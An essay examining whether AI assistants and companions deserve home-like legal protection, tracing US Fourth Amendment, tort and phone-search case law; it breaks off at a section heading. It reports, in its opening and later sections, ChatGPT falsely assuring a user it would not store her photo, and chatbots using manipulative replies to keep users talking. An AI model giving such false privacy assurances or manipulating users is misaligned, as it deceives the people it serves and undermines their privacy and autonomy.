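# Should AI companions and assistants have the legal protections of a home?

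## What does the law protect in a home, and why compare an AI assistant with one?

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions in ordinary language and carries out tasks for its user, often with access to that person's messages, files and accounts. An AI companion is a system that people build or use for a continuing personal relationship, such as friendship, romance or emotional support. The two overlap because many people use general-purpose assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT for company, as the Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026) points out. Many of these systems are now available at any moment on a phone, a wearable or a speaker, and remember earlier conversations.

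People tell AI companions and assistants things that they once kept for a spouse, a close friend or a diary, and mostly said or wrote at home. The law gives the home unusually strong protection against the police, prying by private parties and even some kinds of speech. A home-like protection for AI would give an assistant's user some of the protection the law gives a person at home. The user would hold the right, so the argument doesn't depend on the AI having rights of its own.

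### Where the words go

Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships*, interviewed seventeen people who had had romantic relationships with AI systems. One of them, a young woman in China whose partner was ChatGPT, wanted to send it a photograph of herself but told it she was worried about privacy. ChatGPT replied, "You don't need to worry, I won't store it," and she sent a picture of herself in a new dress by the sea. She also found the setting that stops OpenAI from training on a user's chats. She told the interviewers that it was "hidden away in a corner" and that finding it made her feel deceived.

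The chatbot could not guarantee what it promised. A language model produces text, and the company's systems, its policies and the user's settings determine what happens to a photograph.

ChatGPT and all fourteen services that the interviewees used run on phones, and people usually have these conversations on a phone. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), an Elon University survey of 1,000 Americans who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, 60% said they generally use a phone. Users can enter messages through the keyboard, the camera or the microphone, and the microphone takes in the most. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, notes that a voice session can capture stress and hesitation in the speaker's voice, and the speech of other people in the room who never agreed to take part.

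The message normally travels from the phone to a server that the company runs, because the model needs more computing power than most personal devices have. Amazon's Alexa+ sends every spoken request to Amazon's servers, according to Privacy International's *Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit us?*. Some people, including one of Ma's interviewees, avoid this by running a smaller model on their own hardware, but that takes equipment and skill that most consumers lack.

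After the server sends back an answer, the company ordinarily keeps a record. The user can see part of it as chat history. Another part may be memory, which is facts about the user that the system stores for use in later conversations. To find out what else companies may do with the record, Christakis compared the policies and settings screens of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, xAI's Grok and DeepSeek in February 2026. All five companies used consumer chats to train their models unless the user opted out. At two or more of them, a single click on the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button could override that opt-out for a whole conversation. All five reserved the right to have people read conversations, but only Gemini warned users of this in the interface. Chats that a reviewer had read could be kept for up to three years after the user deleted them. OpenAI had also begun to test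 advertisements in the United States on its free and cheapest paid plans, and it used past chats to help select them if memory was on. Christakis worked from public documents, which show what the companies allow themselves to do but give little evidence of how often employees actually read chats.

A remark to a friend in the kitchen usually leaves no copy, but the same remark to an AI assistant may leave one on the phone and another with the company. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes a vandalism case in which police seized a suspect's phone and, with his passcode and consent, found that he had asked ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windshields. In other cases, investigators have sought the copy held by the AI company.

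### What the law does for a person at home

The law limits the state's entry into a home, penalises snooping by private parties, lets the resident refuse some unwanted speech, and leaves the resident free to read and think there. These protections rest on different bodies of law and bind different parties, though people tend to group them together as "the privacy of the home". The differences matter much more for an assistant than for a house.

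The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution limits state entry into the home by forbidding unreasonable searches and seizures. The government conducts a search when it physically intrudes on protected property or violates a reasonable expectation of privacy, meaning one that a person actually holds and that society accepts as reasonable. Officers normally need a warrant to search, which is a judge's order that rests on probable cause (solid grounds to expect evidence of a crime) and names what they may search and take.

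The idea of a reasonable expectation of privacy comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a public telephone booth and recorded Charles Katz's side of his calls. They never entered the booth, and Katz did not own it, yet the Supreme Court held that they had carried out a search. Without *Katz*, the comparison between a home and an assistant would be much weaker, because someone can read a chat log without entering a home.

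The third-party doctrine weighs against giving AI assistants the protections of a home. Under this rule, information that a person voluntarily gives to someone else loses its constitutional protection against the government, on the theory that the person accepted the risk of the recipient sharing it. The Supreme Court applied the rule to a customer's bank records in 1976. Every message to a cloud-based assistant goes to a third party, so a strict version of the doctrine would leave those messages unprotected. But Best Lawyers reports that the Court declined to apply the doctrine that strictly to phone location data in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026).

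A resident relies on tort law and statutes for protection against private snoopers. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue, usually for money. Trespass is a familiar example, but the tort that matters most for assistants is intrusion upon seclusion. It covers a person who intentionally intrudes on someone's private affairs in a way that a reasonable person would find highly offensive, even without entering the house. Wiretap statutes add penalties for intercepting communications, and plaintiffs have begun to use them against businesses that deploy chatbots. Baker Botts' *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026) counts 30 such lawsuits in 2025, up from 2 in 2021, though the count does not show how many succeed. Beyond these rules, protection varies by state. The United States has no comprehensive federal data privacy law, though at least nineteen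 states have passed their own.

The power to refuse speech at home comes mostly from statutes and local ordinances. In *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), for example, the Supreme Court upheld a federal statute that let householders order a mailer to stop writing to them. Property law also helps, because a salesman who stays on the doorstep after the resident tells him to go is trespassing. The First Amendment protects speakers against the government, so when a legislature helps residents shut speech out, the courts ask whether the law restricts speech too much.

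The Constitution also protects the freedom to read and think at home. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), police searching a man's house for evidence of illegal bookmaking found obscene films in his bedroom, and the state convicted him of possessing them. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction, ruling that Georgia could punish the sale of such films but not private possession of them at home. The Court later allowed states to punish the possession of child pornography even at home.

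With very few exceptions, the US Constitution restrains only governments, not companies. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), private parties had broken into a man's office safe, and his papers had ended up with federal prosecutors. The Supreme Court let the government keep the papers because no official had taken part in the theft. The answer changes if the police ask a private party to do the searching for them. An AI company therefore does not violate the Fourth Amendment by reading its users' chats on its own initiative, or the First by cutting a conversation off. One of Ma's interviewees was furious that a moderator had banned her AI partner from a chat room and, as she saw it, had not let the partner speak for herself. The interviewee might have had a claim under her contract with the platform, but she had none under the Constitution, and her partner had no claim of any kind.

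Treating an AI assistant like a home therefore involves at least two proposals. Judges could extend the Fourth Amendment to keep the police out, but it would take tort law, contract or a new statute to do the same for the company.

### The case for the comparison

Some users have made the comparison themselves. *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion* (Azam, Karim and Das, 2026) draws on 2,909 posts about privacy from 79 Reddit forums over the year to November 2025. One user, writing about the intimate details that companies store as memories and may later sell or exploit, said it was "like having surveillance in my home when I am talking to my friends", and asked whether anyone knew of a safe platform that ran its model locally. Others wrote about their chats much as they might about a diary. The study found posts by searching for words such as "privacy"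 and "tracking", so it shows how worried users describe the problem but not how many users worry. The user who mentioned surveillance at home feared surveillance by the company, so the Fourth Amendment, the strongest of the home's protections, would not have helped.

What people tell AI supports the comparison with a home. Thirteen of Ma's seventeen interviewees had disclosed personal details as the relationship developed, including sexual experiences, traumatic memories, finances, political opinions and medical conditions. People also confide in AI outside romantic relationships. Newsday reports that Alex Suarez, a 74-year-old retired psychologist, records her dreams with AI and sometimes asks it to help analyse them. *When your AI knows you better than anyone*, a commentary on the OECD's AI website, observes that people used to find privacy by shutting the door or keeping a journal in a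 drawer. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, makes a similar comparison with a locked diary and argues that the police should need a warrant for chat logs.

For some users, the phone is more private than the house. One interviewee held a wedding ceremony with her AI partner and bought rings, but she is afraid to wear them when her husband is around. A respondent to the Elon survey described telling the chatbot about depression while putting on "a fake smile" for friends and family. If the law protects the home because people need somewhere to be unguarded, for these users that place is now on a device.

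The constant presence of AI assistants is easier to document. OpenAI says ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by DoNews in a Chinese news item, *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (December 2026). *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that about half of US adults use chatbots, roughly a quarter use them daily and 4% use them almost constantly. About a third own a smart speaker.

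How many of these people have a companion depends heavily on how "companion" is defined. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. The Elon survey's figure is 27% of adult internet users, but it counts anyone who had used AI for amusement in the past six months, and only 9% of that group had used it for romantic chat. The smaller figures better indicate how many people have something like a relationship with an AI.

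In the Elon survey, 73% agreed that they are open and honest when they chat with AI, and 39%, or about one adult internet user in ten, had told it things they would not tell other people. Yet only 31% had a lot of trust, or complete trust, that the conversations were private. One of Ma's interviewees said she could have privacy or she could talk to her partner, and she would choose her partner every time. These doubts could weaken a claim under *Katz*, which requires that a person actually expect privacy. A prosecutor could argue that most users do not. I think the better argument is that users can doubt that a company will keep their conversations private without expecting the police to read them, and the survey had no question about the police.

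### Where the comparison strains

The assistant belongs to a company. Suarez is grateful to the machine but wary of the people who control it, and Privacy International ends its questions to the industry by asking "whose assistant is it really?" The company's ownership does not by itself rule out legal protection for the user, since tenants have Fourth Amendment protection in flats they rent. Tenants are also protected against the owner. In *Hamberger v. Eastman* (1964), New Hampshire's highest court let a couple sue a landlord who had hidden a listening device in their bedroom. But a landlord can supply a flat without hearing what the tenants say in it, whereas an ordinary cloud assistant cannot answer a message without processing it. The analogy therefore supports limits on further uses of a conversation, such as advertising or staff review, more strongly than limits on the processing itself.

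Unlike a diary or a bedroom wall, an assistant also answers back, and it can reassure a user that it is safe to hand over a photograph. Another of Ma's interviewees said his AI partner told him about "herself and her mind", and he gave his first name, age and country in return. Researchers have also found that some chatbots use manipulative replies to keep users from ending a conversation. This doesn't weaken the case for keeping the police out, because a conversation with a spouse has two sides as well. But it complicates the freedom to think at home, which assumes that the resident chose what to let in. The company shapes much of what a user reads from an assistant, so a rule that shielded the conversation from all outside scrutiny would protect the company's influence as well as the user's thoughts.

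Finally, the user invited the companion in by choosing to install it, and the law offers little help to a host who regrets inviting a guest. But an invitation has limits, so a plumber let in to mend a tap may not go through the desk. Users draw similar lines. One Reddit user was looking forward to trying a new companion until it asked for a link to a personal email account, and wrote that "a companion doesn't need access to everything in my email account." It is hard to say what a user has agreed to when the terms are long and the settings obscure. Clicking "accept" may well be enough in contract law. It is much less clear that the woman who sent the photograph, and who found the setting by chance, had agreed to training in any sense a householder would recognise.

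## How does the law keep the state out of the home?

The Fourth Amendment drew on English law that was already almost two centuries old. In *Semayne's Case* (1604), a creditor sued a man who had shut his door on the sheriff. The Court of King's Bench ruled for the man and described a person's house as "his castle and fortress". A sheriff could not break in to collect a private debt, but he could do so on the king's business if he first explained why he had come and asked the occupants to open the door. The protection covered only the householder, his family and his own goods, so nobody could escape the law by fleeing to a friend's house or hiding property there.

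In 1762 the Earl of Halifax, a secretary of state, sent four messengers to arrest John Entick, whom he suspected of writing seditious articles for the weekly *The Monitor*, and to seize his books and papers. They spent four hours in the house, reading what they found in his bureau, writing desk and drawers. Entick sued for trespass. In *Entick v. Carrington* (1765), his lawyers argued that ransacking a man's drawers for evidence was "like racking his body to come at his secret thoughts", and the court held that the warrant was unlawful. *The Property of Every Man is Sacred*, a summary of the case, quotes the chief justice, Lord Camden, as saying that a person's papers are often dear to him. American judges still cite the judgment, although a manuscript report at Lincoln's Inn in London casts doubt on whether Camden spoke two of its most famous passages.

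In *Boyd v. United States* (1886), prosecutors demanded an importer's invoice. The US Supreme Court, relying on *Entick*, found the demand an unreasonable search even though no official had entered a building. It reasoned that the Fourth Amendment's principles applied to every government invasion of "the sanctity of a man's home and the privacies of life". Later decisions removed much of *Boyd*'s protection for papers, which is one reason a chat log is harder to protect from a search than a bedroom.

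Protection for the building itself grew stronger. In January 1970, New York detectives had good evidence that Theodore Payton had murdered the manager of a petrol station. They went to his flat without a warrant, heard music, got no answer and broke the door open with crowbars. Nobody was in, but they found a shell casing that prosecutors later used at his trial. A state statute allowed the entry, but in *Payton v. New York* (1980) the Supreme Court held that such entries were unconstitutional. Police may arrest a suspect in the street without a warrant, but the Court saw "a firm line at the entrance to the house". Officers need consent, a warrant or an emergency to enter, however strong their evidence.

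### Searching a house from the street

Police can learn a lot about a house without going in. In January 1992, two investigators in a car near Danny Kyllo's home in Oregon pointed a thermal imager at the house. The device showed that the garage roof and one wall were hotter than the rest of the building, which suggested the powerful lamps used to grow marijuana indoors. A judge issued a warrant based partly on that evidence, and agents found more than 100 plants.

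In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the scan was itself a search. Under the Court's test, the government searches a home when it uses a device "not in general public use" to explore details it could not previously have learned without physically entering. Such a search is presumptively unreasonable without a warrant.

The government argued that the imager measured only heat on the outside of the building. Justice Scalia answered that a powerful directional microphone also picks up only sound that has already left the house. The government also argued that the scan had revealed nothing intimate, and Scalia replied that inside a home "all details are intimate details". An officer who opens the front door a crack and sees only the rug in the hall has still searched the house. Protecting only intimate details would also be impractical, Scalia reasoned, because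 the police could not know what a scan would reveal until they had looked. A crude imager might show when someone takes a bath each night, while a sophisticated one might show only that a cupboard light is on. If courts applied Scalia's rule to an assistant, a request for a recipe would have as much protection as a confession of adultery.

The condition about "general public use" weakens this protection. Justice Stevens, dissenting, called it "somewhat perverse" because people would lose protection just as intrusive equipment became common. He pointed out that anyone could already rent a thermal imager by telephone. Microphones are far more common, since every smartphone and smart speaker has one. On a literal reading of the condition, the police could listen through these microphones without conducting a search.

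That reading is hard to defend. The Court found a search in *Katz* in 1967, when microphones were already familiar. The Court's own example of a technology in general use was aircraft, and the public routinely flew over people's gardens, just as the police had done. By contrast, few people listen through a stranger's smart speaker, though many talk to their own. *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), a decision on electricity meters by the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, supports this narrower view. The judges read *Kyllo* as exempting a technology only when it is "both widely available and routinely used by the general public", though they added that the Supreme Court had given little guidance.

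Protecting the resident is harder once a recording exists. In *Kyllo*, Scalia agreed with the dissenters that an inference alone is not a search; the unlawful act was measuring the house. If the police lawfully obtain an hour of audio from a kitchen and use software to estimate who was drunk or frightened, *Kyllo* gives the resident little basis to object. With an assistant, a company has often already made the measurement for its own purposes, with the user's agreement.

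### The visitor's implied licence

In 2006 a detective in Miami took a drug-sniffing dog up the path to Joelis Jardines's front door. The dog caught a scent, paced back and forth to find its source and sat down at the door. The visit lasted a minute or two. The police used the result to get a warrant and found marijuana plants inside.

The Supreme Court decided *Florida v. Jardines* (2013) on property grounds, again by five to four. A front porch counts as part of the home, so the detective needed permission to be there. Custom gives everyone an implied licence, or unstated permission, to walk up the front path, knock and wait briefly, but visitors must leave unless the resident asks them to stay. Scalia observed that Girl Scouts and trick-or-treaters follow this custom without legal advice. A police officer may do the same, even in the hope of learning something from the conversation.

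The licence is limited to particular places and purposes. A caller who knocks at the front door may not wander into the back garden, and nobody is customarily invited to explore the porch with a trained dog. Scalia applied the same limits to express permission, so a driver who lets an officer check the boot for a body has not agreed to a search for drugs. Justice Kagan would have reached the same result on privacy grounds. She compared the use of the dog to a stranger's use of very powerful binoculars on the porch, which is both a trespass and an invasion of privacy.

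Users of AI assistants often give this kind of permission. Someone who connects an email account so that an assistant can arrange meetings has let it into a private place for a particular purpose. If the police then asked the company to have the assistant search the inbox for signs of tax fraud, the company would be acting on the police's behalf, so the Fourth Amendment would apply. The user could argue that they had let the assistant in only to arrange meetings.

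The argument has two weaknesses. First, the licence to knock comes from a widely known custom, and no such custom yet exists for assistants. There is only a contract that the company wrote, which may permit a great deal. Second, the property rule in *Jardines* depends on physical intrusion. Tampering with a phone might qualify because a phone is property, much as fixing a GPS tracker to a suspect's car did in *United States v. Jones* (2012), but copying a log from the company's server would not.

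### When the data leaves the house by itself

Naperville, Illinois, runs its own electricity utility. It used $11 million in federal money to replace residents' meters with ones that recorded consumption every fifteen minutes, and it kept the readings for up to three years. Each kind of appliance draws power in a distinctive pattern, so an analyst can compare the readings with a library of these patterns to work out which appliances a household owns and when the residents eat, sleep or go out. Residents could not refuse the meters, and a group of them sued.

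The Seventh Circuit held that collecting the readings was a search. The judges found the data at least as revealing as the thermal image of Kyllo's garage, and smart meters were not yet common enough to count as in general public use. Kerr (2018), in *Public Utility's Recording of Home Energy Consumption Every 15 Minutes*, noted that this protection may therefore end once the meters become that common.

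The city also relied on the third-party doctrine, arguing that residents gave up their privacy when they chose to buy electricity. The court answered that the city was the utility, so there was no third party. The judges also doubted that, even with a third party involved, anyone accepts "near constant monitoring by choosing to have electricity in her home".

The residents still lost, because the Fourth Amendment forbids only unreasonable searches. Utility staff, not detectives, collected the readings without entering anyone's home. Using a lot of electricity is not a crime, and the city had promised not to give customers' data to the police without a warrant or court order. The judges weighed this limited intrusion against the benefits of cheaper power and faster repairs after a blackout. They warned that they might decide differently if the city took readings more often or if the police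 could get them more easily.

This is the most useful of the home cases for protecting assistant data, since it shows that information can keep some of the home's protection after it leaves. It would apply most directly to an assistant provided by a city or a state school. A court might accept routine processing of the conversations, but the argument that the data posed little risk of prosecution would be harder to accept for chats than for electricity use, because people confess to crimes in chats.

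The case helps less with a commercial assistant, because a private company does not conduct a search when it collects messages. People can also do without a chatbot more easily than without electricity, which helps a prosecutor argue that users chose to share what they typed.

### Consent and urgency

Police don't need a warrant if someone with authority over a home lets them in. The consent must be voluntary, but officers don't have to say that the person can refuse. Smart devices have made it easier for police to ask for consent. *The Walls Have Ears... and Eyes... and Noses* (Bishop, 2019) reported that more than 400 American police agencies had partnerships with Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, and could ask residents directly for footage through an online portal, though the owners could refuse.

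Residents sometimes disagree about whether to let the police search their home. In *Georgia v. Randolph* (2006), Janet Randolph told police who had come to a domestic dispute that her husband, Scott, used cocaine. An officer asked Scott for permission to search the house, and he refused. Janet agreed and led the officer to a bedroom, where he found a drinking straw with white powder on it. The Supreme Court ruled the search unlawful as to Scott. The majority reasoned that a sensible visitor would not walk in on one resident's invitation while another stood at the door telling him to stay out. Chief Justice Roberts dissented, arguing that people who share a home accept the risk that someone they live with will let others see it.

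The objector has to be present. If Scott had been at work, his wife's consent would have been enough, and in *Fernandez v. California* (2014) the Court accepted a woman's consent after the police had arrested her objecting partner and taken him away. Many households share one smart speaker, and *Randolph* would rarely help their members, because any adult with access to the account could play its history to an officer while the others were out.

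Access alone does not give a company the same power as a spouse to consent to a search. In *Stoner v. California* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a hotel clerk could not consent to a police search of a guest's room, even though hotel staff enter it to clean, because the right to privacy belonged to the guest. An AI provider is like the hotel in some ways, but it keeps a transcript of what its users say, which a hotel normally does not.

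Urgency is the other main exception. Officers may enter without a warrant if they are chasing a suspect, if someone is about to destroy evidence or if a person inside needs help. Urgency should seldom justify reading a stored conversation without a warrant, because the police can usually ask the company to preserve the record while they apply for one. It may do so when someone's life is in danger.

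### The guest who reports to the police

None of these rules stops a guest from telling the government what he heard. In 1962 Jimmy Hoffa, the president of the Teamsters union, was on trial in Nashville. Edward Partin, a union official, spent time in Hoffa's hotel suite during the trial, heard him talk about bribing jurors and told federal agents. In *Hoffa v. United States* (1966), the Supreme Court accepted that a hotel room deserves protection much as a home does, and assumed that Partin had been working for the government from the start, but still upheld Hoffa's conviction for jury tampering. The Court reasoned that Hoffa, who had let Partin in and spoken freely in front of him, had relied on Partin's loyalty rather than the privacy of the room.

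In *Lewis v. United States* (1966), an undercover agent lied about who he was and went to a dealer's home to buy marijuana. The Court found no Fourth Amendment violation because the dealer had invited him in to do business. In *United States v. White* (1971), an informant wore a hidden transmitter while agents listened by radio, once while he was in the suspect's own house. Four justices reasoned that anyone who risks a companion repeating a conversation also risks the companion broadcasting it. Justice Harlan dissented and would have required a warrant, because he feared that people would stop speaking spontaneously if someone might be secretly listening to any conversation.

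A user of an AI companion looks uncomfortably like Hoffa, because the user chooses to confide in it and the words reach somebody else. The companion also resembles the informant in *White*, since it sends each message to a company during the conversation. Bishop warned that a household device could become "a government informant" against the people who bought it. If judges took the comparison literally, the user would have no Fourth Amendment claim.

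There are good reasons not to take it so literally. Partin could choose whether to talk, and Hoffa misjudged what he would do. With an assistant, the company makes that choice. A company that reads a conversation on its own initiative and calls the police behaves like Partin, and *Hoffa* fits that case fairly well. It fits badly when the police demand the record, because the company has not chosen to betray anyone. Courts compel friends to testify too, as a prosecutor could point out, but a friend testifies from memory, which a defence lawyer can test in front of a jury. A company hands over every word, including late-night remarks that the user has forgotten.

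The informant cases fit best if the police run the companion. Since the agent in *Lewis* could lie about his identity, a police force could probably offer a chatbot under a false name and read whatever a suspect typed to it. Secretly altering a companion that the suspect already used would be harder to justify, because an informant who may report what a suspect tells him still may not search the suspect's premises. In *Gouled v. United States* (1921), an acquaintance acting for army investigators pretended to pay a suspect a friendly visit at his office and took papers while the suspect was out. The Court held that this was an unreasonable search.

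*Gouled* and *Jardines* support treating the assistant as a guest with a limited licence. This comparison suits assistants that can open files and accounts, because it separates what the user showed them from what they went looking for. It is less useful for ordinary conversation. As Justice Alito noted in his *Jardines* dissent, the law often upholds a host's consent even if the visitor had hidden aims that would have made the host refuse. An assistant that answers a question and keeps a record has done what its users generally expect, whatever the company later does with the record.

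A smart speaker can also resemble a fixture, more like the wiring than a visitor. A couple who argue near a speaker that switched on by mistake have not confided in anyone, and neither has a child in the next room or a dinner guest who never noticed the device, so *Hoffa* does not apply to them. The Seventh Circuit's remark about electricity applies more strongly, because a resident who buys a speaker to play music has hardly agreed to be overheard by the police.

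The same device can therefore be a household fixture at some times and a confidant at others. Courts would do better to classify each piece of information by how the assistant got it than to choose one label for the machine. This is awkward for people with AI companions, because the things they deliberately confide are the most private material on the device, yet the law of the home protects them least.

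### Does the law overvalue the house?

The legal scholar Stephanie Stern argues in *The Inviolate Home* (2010) that judges give too much weight to the physical building. In her view, they protect parts of a property where little private life goes on, and they forbid searches that touch the living space but do hardly any harm to the relationships inside it. She finds limited evidence that people need the whole house to be inviolable to flourish, and she wants courts to protect intimate association and other privacy interests more directly. Feminist critics raise a different objection, that domestic privacy has sheltered abusers.

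On Stern's approach, the warmth of Kyllo's garage roof would deserve little protection, but a long conversation with an AI companion about a failing marriage might deserve a lot, wherever the user was. Her argument undermines the claim that an assistant should be protected because it is like a house, though it also gives users a better reason for protection. It is unclear whether she would count a bond with a machine as intimate association, since the phrase normally refers to relationships between people.

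The best reply is the practical one in *Kyllo*. If the law protected only intimate details, the police would have to know what they would find before they searched. A rule based on the front door is easier to follow, because officers can see the door and know without legal advice that they need a warrant to go through it. The reply is even stronger for chat logs, because someone would have to read a log to learn whether it was intimate enough to be protected.

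But a conversation has no physical entrance, so a bright-line rule for assistants would need a different boundary. Bishop proposes sorting smart-home information by type and treating audio, room layouts and simple alerts separately. Police can tell an audio file from a low-battery warning without opening either. A similar rule for assistants could require a warrant for the content of any conversation, dull or intimate, and leave the treatment of other data open to debate.

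## Do the limits on phone searches cover the assistant on the phone?

In *Riley v. California* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that police must generally get a warrant before searching the data on a mobile phone, whatever the data contains, even if they have lawfully taken the phone from someone under arrest. *Riley* therefore already protects many conversations with AI assistants. But the justices were thinking about a device that stores and displays information, and an assistant can also go through its owner's accounts and report what it finds.

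### Two arrests and a cigarette packet

Police stopped David Riley for driving with expired registration tags, learned that his licence was suspended and impounded his car. They found two handguns under the bonnet, arrested him and took a smartphone from his trouser pocket. An officer noticed that some words on the phone were preceded by the letters "CK", which he believed stood for "Crip Killers", slang for members of the Bloods gang. About two hours later, a detective who specialised in gangs searched the phone and found videos and photographs, including some of Riley in front of a car that police suspected had been involved in a shooting. Riley was sentenced to 15 years to life.

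The Court heard his case together with Brima Wurie's. Police had arrested Wurie after an apparent drug sale. At the station his flip phone kept ringing, and its outer screen showed calls from "my house". Officers opened the phone, pressed two buttons to get the number and traced it to a block of flats. They then got a warrant for his flat, where they found 215 grams of crack cocaine and a gun.

The police had no warrant for either phone search. They relied on an old rule that lets police search a person they arrest. *Chimel v. California* (1969) had justified the rule on the grounds that an arrested person might reach for a weapon or destroy evidence. In *United States v. Robinson* (1973), an officer had opened a crumpled cigarette packet from an arrested driver's pocket and found heroin. The Court upheld the search, even though the officer had no particular reason to fear the packet, because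 it wanted a simple rule for every arrest. If the law treated a phone like the packet, both phone searches were legal.

Chief Justice Roberts found that neither justification applied to data. Officers may check whether someone has hidden a razor blade between a phone and its case, but the data cannot hurt them. The governments argued that officers might learn from a phone that the suspect's friends were on their way, but they offered no evidence that this had ever happened. They also argued that someone could wipe the phone remotely, and that it might lock and encrypt its contents. Roberts had seen only a couple of anecdotes about remote wiping, and he pointed out that officers could switch the phone off or put it in a foil bag that blocks radio signals. In an emergency, they could still search without a warrant.

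The federal government also claimed that searching a phone was "materially indistinguishable" from searching a wallet. Roberts replied that this was like equating a horse ride with a flight to the moon. A phone holds many kinds of record, such as prescriptions, bank statements and videos, which reveal more together than separately. It also holds far more of each kind, and the records can go back years. Someone might carry a note reminding him to call Mr Jones, but not a record of every message the two had exchanged for months. Phones also contain information that people didn't previously carry in their pockets, such as searches about symptoms and a record of the owner's movements. The average smartphone user had installed 33 apps, according to a brief by EPIC, a privacy group, that the Court cited.

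Roberts then compared a phone with a house. Judge Learned Hand had written in 1926 that searching a man's pockets was quite different from ransacking his house for anything incriminating. Roberts wrote that this was no longer true if the pocket contained a phone. He reasoned that a phone search would typically reveal more than the most exhaustive search of a house, because a phone holds records that people used to keep at home and others that no home ever contained.

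This passage is the best support in American case law for giving a device the protections of a home. But it relies mostly on the volume of data a device holds, and that reasoning fits an assistant imperfectly. An assistant's memory of its user may be only a page long, yet it can reveal more than a thousand photographs would, because software has already picked out what matters. The passage's point about combining records applies better, since a useful assistant combines them.

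California suggested that police should be free to look at anything on a phone that had a paper equivalent. The Supreme Court rejected the idea because judges would have to decide whether an email was like a letter or a voicemail like a phone message slip. A chat that is partly a diary, partly a web search and partly a conversation would be even harder to classify. Justice Alito, who agreed with the result, thought it odd that police could read a paper phone bill in a suspect's pocket without a warrant, but not the same numbers in a call log. He invited legislatures to draw finer distinctions.

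### Data stored somewhere else

The opinion dealt separately with files in the cloud, which are stored on a company's servers. The government conceded that its power to search an arrested person did not extend to them. Roberts compared searching them to finding a key in a suspect's pocket and using it to unlock a house. But an officer looking at a screen often cannot tell where a file is stored, which Roberts treated as another reason to require a warrant. He did not say whether a warrant for a phone also covers the accounts the phone can open.

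The UNC School of Government's *May Search Warrants for Cell Phones Include Connected Cloud Services?* found little law on that question. One argument for including cloud services is that they work like part of the phone and users choose to install them. But a phone may connect to its owner's email, files, social media and holiday bookings, so a warrant covering them all would reach nearly everything digital about the person. The article advises officers to ask for express permission to search cloud services, and judges to specify what they are allowing. In 2014, a federal magistrate judge in Kansas raised the same worry about breadth and wanted the police to explain in advance what they would search and how.

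Investigators sometimes apply for a separate warrant for a cloud account. In the Eleventh Circuit case *United States v. McCall* (2023), a man had allegedly used his phone to arrange an armed robbery of a poker game he was losing, and police got a warrant for the iCloud account that backed up the phone. Such a warrant can still be too broad. The Gazette (2026) reports that in *United States v. Tew*, decided in April 2026, the Tenth Circuit held that a warrant for a woman's cloud account was unconstitutional. The judges noted that such a search covers every device that has used the account, but they upheld her convictions because the agents had relied on the warrant in good faith.

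Some assistants answer simple requests with a small model on the phone and send harder ones to a server, often without showing the user which they have done. If protection depended on where the processing happened, two questions typed a minute apart could be protected differently. Roberts observed that it generally makes little difference to users where their data is stored. That is a good reason to require a warrant for data on the phone and on the server, but it doesn't follow that a single warrant should cover both.

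### When an officer questions the assistant

Suppose the police suspect that a bookkeeper stole cash from her employer in March. They have her unlocked phone and a warrant to search it for evidence of the theft. Instead of scrolling, an officer opens her AI assistant, which has access to her email, calendar and bank account, and types, "Where did I get extra money this year?"

If the officer had only read old chats stored on the phone, this would have been an ordinary phone search, and the warrant would cover it as long as the chats might contain evidence of the theft. But when the officer types a question, the phone sends it to the company's server, which may add facts it has stored about the bookkeeper from earlier conversations. The officer is now using data from outside the phone, although nobody has served a demand on the company. The federal statute on such demands, the Stored Communications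 Act, probably does not apply, since the UNC School of Government reads it as covering only warrants that require a provider to disclose something. The Fourth Amendment still applies because a government officer is conducting the search.

The assistant then goes through her mailbox and bank records. This closely resembles Roberts's key, except that software does the searching and reports what it finds. A warrant that mentions only the phone probably does not cover this step. Otherwise the police could learn the contents of a mailbox they had no authority to open. A prosecutor could argue that the officer saw only a short answer and never read the thousands of emails behind it, and some scholars think that a search of data happens only when a person sees it. Even on that view, the officer chose what to look for, and the answer reveals what is in the accounts.

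Connecting more services might weaken the bookkeeper's position. In Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* (2026), a panel of lawyers thought the Fourth Amendment should protect AI chats. But they warned that a court might find no reasonable expectation of privacy if a user relied on layers of AI agents or third-party plug-ins, because so many companies could have access to the data. That would be a strange result for the bookkeeper, whose bank and email provider each had her records before she installed the assistant. She connected the accounts so that one program could help her, not so that more people could read her records.

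The assistant creates its answer only when the officer asks for it. That alone should not make the answer unlawful, because police may analyse what they lawfully seize, and a laboratory report is also newly created. But the assistant may be wrong about where the money came from. The officer's question also becomes part of the chat history and may change what the assistant remembers about the phone's owner. If the assistant reads mail that arrived after police took the phone, the search begins to resemble a wiretap, which requires more than an ordinary warrant under federal law.

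No court appears to have ruled on a police officer's use of a suspect's own assistant. The closest debate is about AI tools that police run on data already extracted from phones. Jennifer Granick, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, argues that officers may review only information for which they have probable cause. The Emerging Litigation Podcast quotes her as saying that officers who are investigating a few porch robberies, and have no reason to suspect a criminal ring, may not "fish through the data on a hunch". By that standard, the officer's question about a whole year's income is too broad for an investigation of a theft in March.

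A judge could deal with this by listing the permitted questions in the warrant, much as the Kansas magistrate wanted a search plan. The officer might then see less of the bookkeeper's life than by scrolling through her messages, though software would still have gone through all of it.

### Warrants for a whole phone

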